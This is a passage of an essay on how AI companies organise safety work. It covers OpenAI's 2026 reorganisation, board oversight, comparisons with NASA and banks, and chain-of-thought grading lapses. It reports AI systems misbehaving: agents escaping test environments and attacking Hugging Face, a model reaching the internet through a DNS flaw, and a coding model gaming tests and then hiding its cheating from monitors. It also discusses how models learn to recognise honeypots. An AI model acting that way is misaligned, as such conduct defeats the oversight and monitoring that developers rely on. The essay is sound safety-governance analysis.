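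*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the merger, says that Glaese reports to Chen. If so, a warning from one of Jain's evaluators goes through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches the chief executive, Sam Altman, and both Glaese and Chen are responsible for research as well as safety. Glaese is about as good a choice as a critic could hope for, since she ran alignment before she got the combined job, but the reporting line would be the same under someone who had never done alignment research.

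It's too early to judge the merger by its results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, days after the memo became public, so the new structure can hardly have caused the attack and had no real chance to prevent it. The company paused some training in August and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Those decisions show that a company with an integrated safety team can still pause training or hold back a model, at least after a public attack.

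The change itself was also disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a *Wired* report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization when those models were found to be escaping their test environments. People who have just changed managers may not know whom to call. Stan counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead, so some of the staff had already been through a similar change.

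### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to work out whether its models could cause catastrophes. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, the team was responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and had to combine this work in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and that the company described the change as streamlining. Constantin (2026) added in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody seemed to have lost a job, but that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

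"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on August 18. The spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same denial and reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

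Both accounts say that senior people handle each kind of risk separately, and OpenAI's adds only that these people report to Jain. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. He had arrived from Anthropic in February. OpenAI's statement listed three research leaders and their shared boss but no head of Preparedness. Whether those three leaders make up a team depends partly on how "team" is defined.

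The more important question is who now combines the specialists' findings. If a model gives only modest help with biology and only modest help with hacking, each specialist might reasonably report that it is below the threshold in her area. But someone might use the model to break into a laboratory supplier and then plan an experiment with what he stole, and neither specialist would have tested for that. The Preparedness team used to write the combined reports. Jain could write them or ask somebody else to, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

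This wasn't the first time OpenAI had spread the work out. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities, some on evaluations and some on safeguards. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also reports that the head of Preparedness had left the role weeks earlier to become an intern on a healthcare team. That December, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), OpenAI advertised for a new head to lead the technical strategy and execution of the whole framework. Scandinaro got the job and held it for about six months. In about sixteen months, OpenAI dispersed the work, hired someone to lead it, and then dispersed it again or did something very similar.

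OpenAI did the same to a smaller group early in 2026. It disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and moved the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. All seven may have continued to do useful work, but outsiders can no longer ask what the team found or whether it got what it needed.

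### The Safety Advisory Group

When OpenAI spread out its preparedness work in 2025, it also consolidated all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a spokesperson told Obsolete. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been at OpenAI for five years and had led the group for about two months. She decided which safeguards a model needed. The position was to rotate every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

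A committee like this can make up for some of the weaknesses of dispersing specialists. The specialists bring their findings to people from across the company, who can compare them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the committee's recommendations also contribute to the written justification for accepting any risk that remains after safeguards.

However, the group can only make recommendations. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The yearly rotation may weaken the group further. A chair who expects to return to an ordinary job within a year has to consider that her next boss may be someone whose launch she is now reviewing. She also has little time to learn a difficult job. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, the same month as the merger, so OpenAI lost an experienced reviewer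 while it was changing the reporting line beneath her old committee.

The 2025 framework also did not name the group's members, and people can't take a concern to a committee if they don't know who is on it. A former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised about safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

The board committee has more formal power. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards for the US government, joined that board in September 2026. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. When the attorneys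 general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, calls this the most important concession they obtained.

But directors who meet only occasionally rely on others to tell them what needs deciding. A sharp critic of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Without its own staff, the committee learns about a model from the people who want to release it, or from safety staff who report to them.

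### Musk's case against a safety department

Elon Musk has defended having no separate safety team. In February 2026, after press reports that his company xAI had lost most of its safety staff, he wrote on X that safety was everyone's job. He dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to calm outsiders, and said Tesla and SpaceX made safe products without them.

Musk has a point about safety-washing, and engineers who believe safety is someone else's job may take less care. The person who writes a grader would do better to look for ways to cheat it than to wait for a specialist to find them.

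The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. Government agencies set safety standards for cars and license rocket launches, so a carmaker without a safety department still has to satisfy regulators. A rocket explosion is also an obvious failure, whereas a model that has learned to cheat can look like a success. Some safety work also needs specialists. Making safety part of every engineer's job doesn't give an engineer who speeds up training runs the expertise to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

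Two former xAI employees described something quite different from shared responsibility. They told *The Verge* that month that colleagues had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety. One called safety a "dead org", and one claimed that Musk was actively trying to make the company's chatbot, Grok, "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Both spoke anonymously, and people who left may have been unhappier than those who stayed. But their account fits events a few weeks earlier, when users got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors.

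If the former employees are right about Musk, a safety department that reported to him would not have changed much. Changing whom a safety team reports to helps when an executive below the chief executive is holding back warnings. If the chief executive has heard the warnings and doesn't care, it does little, and only a board, a regulator or the public can do much about the problem.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

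Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee how the company applies it. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take the role. Under the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025, this officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Before the company goes ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that elects some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

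Kaplan, who judges the safeguards, has also been one of the company's leading researchers. His role looks more integrated with research than independent of it, even though his title suggests a separate check. He has enough standing to get a problem fixed, and he understands the models as well as anyone, but he also has a large stake in the research going well. Sending the evidence to the board and the trust partly offsets this, but they see it after the two executives have decided.

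Google DeepMind relies more on committees. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), the company describes a Responsibility and Safety Council led by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its senior director of responsibility, Helen King. Neither job is a research post. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, studies extreme risks from very powerful models and works with the first council. Under the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, such councils approve the company's plans when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

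A council led by a chief operating officer is further from the research than any safety oversight OpenAI had below its board after July 2026. But the chief operating officer still answers for the company's performance, and a council that reviews finished plans depends on researchers to give it the right facts. Neither company's published documents describe a safety reviewer whose staff and budget only the board controls.

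### What NASA learned twice

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it over their engineers' objections. The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' opposition.

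At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the shuttle's boosters, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The commission thought this left safety staff without the independence they needed. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety work throughout the agency.

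NASA created the office, but on February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not really done what the Rogers Commission wanted. The head of the new office lacked direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, whose funding still came from the programmes and centres they were supposed to check.

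The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The recommendation carries over well to AI companies, where controlling a team's compute gives the kind of power over it that controlling its budget gave at NASA. A safety team that reports to the chief executive is only partly independent of the head of research if it has to ask them for chips.

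The Challenger disaster is a complicated argument for independent safety staff. The engineers who recognised the danger worked on the boosters every day, and a safety office in Washington would probably have known less about the seals. The engineers needed a way to get their warning past their own managers. A separate safety team could have provided one, but only if the engineers had thought to call it.

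The comparison with the shuttle accidents has other limits. Before Challenger, NASA had records of damaged seals from earlier flights and a physical explanation for why cold would make the problem worse. An AI evaluator often has only a worrying test result and several theories about what it means. A shuttle launch also gives reviewers a clear point at which to object, whereas an AI company may have been using a model internally for weeks before releasing it. Finally, both accident investigations worked backwards from a disaster. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew before Challenger, under much the same reporting lines, and flew 87 more between the two accidents. The investigators could explain how a weak reporting line contributed to each accident, but they couldn't measure how much safer a stronger one would have made the other flights.

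### Risk managers at American banks

Banks offer a better test in this respect, because there are many of them and they are organised in different ways. A bank's risk managers, like a safety team, are supposed to restrain colleagues who make money by taking risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large, publicly traded American bank holding companies, using data from 1995 to 2010.

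They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It covered, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was one of its five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They then compared the index with what happened to the bank afterwards. One of their main measures was tail risk, the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days).

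During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, better operating performance and better share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next. The finding about profits could help persuade an AI company to accept a stronger safety function, since it suggests that restraint needn't make a company less successful.

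The study can't show that strong risk managers were the cause. The researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, but a cautious new chief executive might both promote the chief risk officer and stop making dangerous loans. The index also measures rank and pay more than reporting lines. The study supports giving the person in charge of risk enough standing to win an argument. By that standard, the arrangement OpenAI adopted in July 2026 doesn't look good. If Glaese reports to Chen, OpenAI's head of safety is two levels below the chief research officer.

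How much of this carries over to AI depends on the kind of risk. Banks have decades of data on bad loans, and a risk manager can often put a price on a worrying position. A bank's losses also show up in its share price every day. Nobody has comparable data for a model that might help with a weapon or deceive its developers. AI safety staff will often have to win arguments without a convincing number, so they may need more standing than a bank's risk managers.

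### Embedded researchers and a separate reviewer

A company can see problems early and still have them reported independently if it places most of its safety researchers in the research teams, as Chen wanted, and adds a small review office whose head reports to the board. The researchers work on graders, data and experiments from the start. The review office checks the evidence on important models and listens to anyone whose manager has turned them down.

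In the earlier example, integrated safety staff noticed 80 problems, and three managers who each passed on 80% of warnings let 41 of them reach the chief executive. Suppose the staff take half of the other 39 to the review office, and the office passes on 90% of those. About 18 more problems then reach the chief executive, for a total of 59. That is more than the independent team's 45, and slightly more than the integrated team's total when each manager passed on 90%. The office might also find a few of the 20 problems that nobody on the research teams noticed, but probably not many, because these are likely to be the hardest to see.

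This result depends on staff being willing to go to the office. The company has to tell them that they may go without their manager's permission, and managers have to treat this as normal. If the first person to go gets a reputation for disloyalty, others may not follow. The office can make this easier by talking to every research team regularly, so that a conversation with a reviewer doesn't look like an accusation.

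The office also needs its own access to models, training records and compute. The board should set its budget at least a year ahead to avoid the weakness that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found at NASA. Only the company's board should be able to appoint or dismiss the head of the office. The head should serve for several years, unlike the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because someone who expects to return to a research team next year has a reason to go easy on that team now.

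Such an office needn't be large. Suppose a company with 60 safety researchers puts 50 of them in research teams and 10 in the office. If it releases a model every six weeks, or about nine a year, and each review takes four people three weeks, the reviews take 108 person-weeks a year. Ten people working 45 weeks a year have 450 person-weeks, so they would spend about a quarter of their time on releases. They could use the rest to look at training runs, repeat important tests and follow up on what colleagues tell them.

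The design also has weaknesses. Embedded researchers may become less careful because they expect the office to catch what they miss, and the office may assume that people so close to the work would have noticed anything serious. Reviewers who spend years away from research will fall behind, so some should come from the research teams and return after a few years, even if the office's head does not. A board with no technical members may not understand what the office tells it, though OpenAI's committee is better able to than most because it includes Kolter and Christiano.

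OpenAI already has safety researchers close to model development, a group that reviews evidence from across the company, and a board committee that can delay a release. But the review group advises the same leadership that decides on launches. If the group's chair reported to Kolter's committee instead, and had her own staff and a longer term, OpenAI could keep most of what Chen wanted from the merger. The directors would also no longer have to rely on research executives to tell them when something was wrong.

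## How to keep ideas and information moving between the teams

Safety staff can act only on what colleagues tell them or let them see, wherever the company places them. A good reporting line helps warnings reach the company's leaders, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and that person is often on another team and busy with something else.

### What each team needs to hear

Safety staff need to hear about training plans while the plans can still change. The plans that matter most to them involve new graders, new sources of data (especially text written by earlier models, which can pass on those models' faults) and changes to how a model reasons. They also need to hear about results nobody can explain, including surprising improvements, which capabilities researchers under a deadline are likely to accept without investigating.

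Capabilities staff need evaluation failures reported in a form they can use. Telling an engineer that "the model is sometimes deceptive" doesn't help her much. It is more useful to tell her that a particular snapshot falsely claimed to have performed tests in 14 of 200 runs, especially if the transcripts are attached. If safety researchers have a method that fixes the problem, they should hand over working code, since few people will rebuild a method from a paper during a training run.

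OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company runs evaluations throughout training and uses the results in its training plans. This is sensible, but safety staff should keep some test cases to themselves, even though they should describe failures fully. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training a model on honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), or on similar examples, may teach it to recognise tests. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 cases that the capabilities team has seen and 20 of 100 that it hasn't. After a fix, the model fails 2 of the first hundred and 15 of the second, which means it has mostly learned the cases the team saw. If the safety team had shared all 200, everybody would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

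### Logs, meetings, rotations and planning

Shared code and logs carry facts that nobody thought to report. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through this system. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. (A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the engineers already knew what had happened.)

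Read access to the training code is just as useful, since a safety researcher can then check what a grader receives without asking its author. But she can't learn from the code why someone chose that grader, or from the logs what the team plans to train next.

Joint meetings are better than written reports for sharing suspicions. A researcher who would never file a report about a curve that looks wrong to her may mention it in a meeting, and someone from the other team may recognise the pattern. By the following week, people forget most of what was raised unless somebody keeps a list of open questions with a person responsible for each.

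Rotations between the teams spread know-how that people never mention because they take it for granted. A safety researcher who spends three months building training environments learns which checks her colleagues skip when they are behind schedule. A capabilities engineer who spends three months trying to catch a model lying will probably write better graders. Managers can lend people quickly when they want to. Calvin French-Owen, who wrote *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) three weeks after leaving the company, recalls that the team launching Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked ChatGPT's managers for experienced engineers and had two the next day.

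A seat in planning gives safety staff the earliest warning, before anyone has spent compute on an idea, but it's less useful in a company that does little of its planning in meetings. When French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, he was told there wasn't one, though OpenAI had one by the time he wrote. Small groups started projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one, and whichever team planned to do the work usually made the technical decisions. A safety lead at such a company could have attended every planning meeting and missed most of its plans. Tying notice to the safety team to something researchers already have to do would work better. For example, if researchers must register a training environment before adding it to a large run, the registration can alert the safety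 team automatically.

### A safety method that made products better

Colleagues will tell a safety team more if they expect to get something useful back. The best-known safety method that proved useful to other teams is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of them safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

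A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The researchers used many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each clip a score r and predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is 73%. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. As the agent trained to get high scores, people compared more clips, and the reward model improved. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

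OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Long Ouyang and colleagues used it as part of the training for InstructGPT, and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November, used much the same method. Without this method, capabilities researchers would have had to look for a gain like that in much bigger models.

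This kind of overlap gives capabilities staff a reason to follow the safety team's work and lend it engineers, and it lets the safety team try its methods on the largest models. In *Is OpenAI OK?*, the essayist Gwern argues that a company that drives out its safety researchers sacrifices future progress, because it also loses the people who would have thought of the next RLHF. This prediction is hard to test, since Gwern expects such a company to look healthy and report bigger revenues long after its decline has begun.

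RLHF can also teach a model to flatter or mislead its raters, because they reward what looks right to them. A product team has strong reasons to adopt RLHF but less reason to study this flaw, at least until customers complain, because it matters more for safety than for sales.

### Why some safety researchers keep ideas back

The same overlap makes some safety researchers reluctant to share. They think RLHF brought forward the boom in commercial chatbots and the race that followed, and they worry that a new insight into how models work could suggest a cheaper way to train them. Christiano defended RLHF research in a 2023 essay, arguing that it had little effect on the pace of AI because companies had other ways to make models useful. He thought avoiding RLHF would at best have created an overhang, in which people underestimate what models can do for longer and progress is more abrupt later.

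Whether a researcher should share an idea depends largely on how soon someone else would have had it. Sharing does little harm if three other groups will reach the idea within six months, but an idea that nobody else is close to may speed up the whole field once it is in a company's code. She is badly placed to judge this about her own work. If she keeps the idea to herself, she can't try it on large models or have colleagues look for mistakes, and if they find out, they will wonder what else she is hiding.

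A safety researcher can keep an idea back in good faith if her colleagues don't need it and she never promised it to them. They need to know about a flaw she finds in a grader, but not about a trick that would make training 10% cheaper. Her employer paid for the trick and probably owns it, though, so it's better for her to avoid such projects than to finish them and hide the results. She can tell her manager which kinds of work she won't do so that he can plan around her.

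### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

If a grader reads a model's chain of thought and penalises any mention of cheating, the model can raise its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw both in 2025. Their coding model made tests pass without solving the problem, and often stated this plan in its chain of thought. When they penalised those plans, the model cheated less at first, but with enough training it went back to cheating and hid its intentions.

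Capabilities staff who agree to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning are therefore giving up a method that works for a while. They have to judge the model by its actions and answers, and when it cheats, they have to fix the environment it exploited. They also take on the dull engineering work of making every environment remove the reasoning from transcripts before passing them to a grader, and testing that it does.

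Chains of thought give safety staff evidence they can't easily get another way. OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate how hundreds of agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a story from *The Wall Street Journal* published by Hindustan Times. The evidence is better if models are bad at disguising their reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that they currently are. OpenAI also uses safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code its agents write, so it would still have other safeguards if chain-of-thought monitoring failed.

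The agreement should also limit how the capabilities team responds when safety staff read something alarming in a model's reasoning. Fixing the flawed test leaves the reasoning informative, but discarding every snapshot whose reasoning mentions cheating may select for models that don't mention it. Redwood Research raises the same worry about selecting against any cheating that developers observe.

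### Lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has repeatedly broken the rule by accident. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time. A separate error had already exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

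The problem with an earlier model, Opus 4, seems to have been that Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this kind of training, so staff had no clear commitment to keep. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" (Anthropic, 2025). The next Opus model, 4.6, had both errors.

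OpenAI found its own lapses by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector it had built. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of single attempts at a task). Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's investigation, wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models.

The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down each time. That is only 15 trajectories per million (Redwood Research's post multiplies the same percentages and gets 150, apparently a slip). In a very large run, this might still be enough to teach the model not to mention that goal, without changing OpenAI's general measure of monitorability (how well monitors can detect misbehaviour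 from a model's reasoning and actions). Redwood Research couldn't tell whether the run was that large. OpenAI's staff know, but they consider the amount of RL compute commercially sensitive.

Anthropic's larger error should have been easy to catch. Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of what the graders received.

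| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

Someone reading samples would almost certainly have caught the first error, provided they knew that reasoning shouldn't be there. For rare errors, a company needs an automatic test, such as changing only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the grader's score changes by more than its usual random variation. Redwood Research estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

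Neither company seems to have acted in bad faith, and both disclosed the errors publicly. Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview was safe also relied little on chains of thought, so Redwood Research doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. But a couple of person-weeks is very little to devote to a promise that covers every training run. The agreement needs an owner whose job includes checking all the environments and who can keep a new one out of a run until it passes.

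### What OpenAI's safety-case guidelines commit it to

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to the RL training of its most capable models.

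The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would let both teams investigate an incident from the same record. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, for example into training data or grading. Under the guidelines, the research leaders in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That recommendation could greatly improve the flow of information, because it would give research leaders a personal reason to ask what their teams haven't told the safety team.

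The document is a weak promise, though. OpenAI calls its contents best practices that it expects to change, and safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had begun to apply the guidelines. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would also help capabilities staff, because a blocked attempt can reveal a bad grader before anything goes wrong.

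A company can obey the rule about graders and still end up with a model whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September *The Information* reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", so the cause of the decrease is still not publicly clear.

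In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a proposal in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted it, and it called for companies to avoid designs that reason at length without writing the reasoning down. Balesni and colleagues also wrote a similar proposal. OpenAI's research leaders agree that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI. Such a commitment would be much harder on capabilities staff than the rule about graders, because they might have to give up a better model. In the meantime, the teams have a common way to measure monitorability. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added results for older models to their system cards, so researchers at any company can see whether a new design makes monitoring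 harder.

### Secrecy that nobody intends

French-Owen saw OpenAI grow from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, which raised the number of possible pairs of colleagues from about 500,000 to about 4.5 million. By the end of that year he had been there longer than roughly 70% of the staff, so most people had had less than a year to learn who would want to know about an odd result. Teams independently wrote the same things, and he came across half a dozen code libraries for jobs such as managing queues. He also found that OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders assumed but didn't publish most of it.

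The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from understanding what is going on, even when nobody is hiding anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the loss of the space shuttle, she described how NASA's engineers and managers discussed damage to the booster seals for years in official reviews. As the information moved up, the presentations became shorter and left out much of the engineers' uncertainty. Specialists in other areas had no good way to question them, and people came to expect damage that had once alarmed them.

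The same could happen to a safety finding about a model. An evaluator writes ten pages on a fall in monitorability and says she doesn't know why it happened. Her manager cuts this to a paragraph, and the chief executive reads that monitorability is "slightly lower but acceptable". Each summary is defensible, but the last one omits her uncertainty. The remedy is to pass her main uncertainty upwards in her own words, with a link to the full evidence, and to let decision-makers question her directly.

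### Secrecy on purpose

AI companies also restrict information deliberately. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided access to sensitive projects into "tents". Staff working on its first reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. French-Owen describes several Slack workspaces with different permissions. He also says outsiders were so curious about the company that he regularly read news about it before anyone announced it internally.

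There is a good case for such restrictions. A rival or foreign government that learns how to train a model more cheaply gains much of the value of the company's research, and the company can't take the knowledge back. A leak can also damage safety directly. Pachocki worried that talk about Astra's design would start an industry-wide race towards models nobody can monitor. Restrictions also limit what a misbehaving model can reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists fewer standing privileges among the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack.

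But a safety researcher outside a tent can't question a design she has never heard of. People may also stop telling her things they are allowed to share, because staying quiet is safer than guessing what is allowed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, told the *Journal* that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His dismissal means he is not a neutral witness, and OpenAI's research leaders replied in a statement that spirited and highly critical debates happen there every day (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

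In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. She studied 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, using interviews, observation, a questionnaire for members and ratings from people outside the teams. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as discussing errors and seeking feedback, and teams that did more of this performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability did not predict learning behaviour once she controlled for psychological safety. Teams had more psychological safety when their leaders coached them and when they had the information and resources they needed.

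The study can't establish that feeling safe caused the better performance, since success may make teams feel safer. Furniture makers also don't share AI companies' worries about espionage. Still, the result about confidence is a useful warning for AI companies, which hire very able people and might expect them to speak up just because they are able. A research lead who thanks someone in front of the team for reporting that her own grader was faulty probably encourages openness more than a policy would.

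### A rule for restricted projects

A company can protect its secrets and still let its safety team see them, because the risk of a leak depends mostly on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of a leak that year is 4.9%. Telling five safety researchers as well raises it to 5.4%, while telling all 3,000 employees would raise it to 95%. Executives should accept the extra half a percentage point when the secret is a design that could weaken the company's monitoring.

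The company could require that at least two named safety researchers get the same access to each restricted project as the people working on it, from the day it starts, including the architecture, the training code and the logs. The head of safety would keep a list of all such projects, since nobody can ask to see a project they don't know exists. The named researchers would not be allowed to share the design, but they could tell colleagues what follows from it, for example that the next model will do less of its reasoning in writing and that the current monitors will miss more.

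Recent agreements with outside evaluators contain terms that would work inside a company too. Anthropic gave staff from METR "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them except in named categories, such as model architectures. A short list of secrets is easier to follow than a general instruction to be careful. (For the named safety researchers, though, architecture has to be off that list, because it affects what they can monitor.)

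OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, their access may include model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A safety researcher inside the company should have the same right. If a project lead refuses to show her something, she should be able to say so in her evaluation and explain which of her conclusions are less certain as a result.

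The named researchers will have few people to consult, and they may come to see the project as its own team does. There may also be too few of them. If 20 restricted projects had two readers each, and each researcher covered four projects, the company would need ten researchers, or a sixth of a safety team of 60. It would need fewer if each restriction expired after 90 days unless an executive renewed it with a written reason.

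## How to decide when a model may be trained further or released

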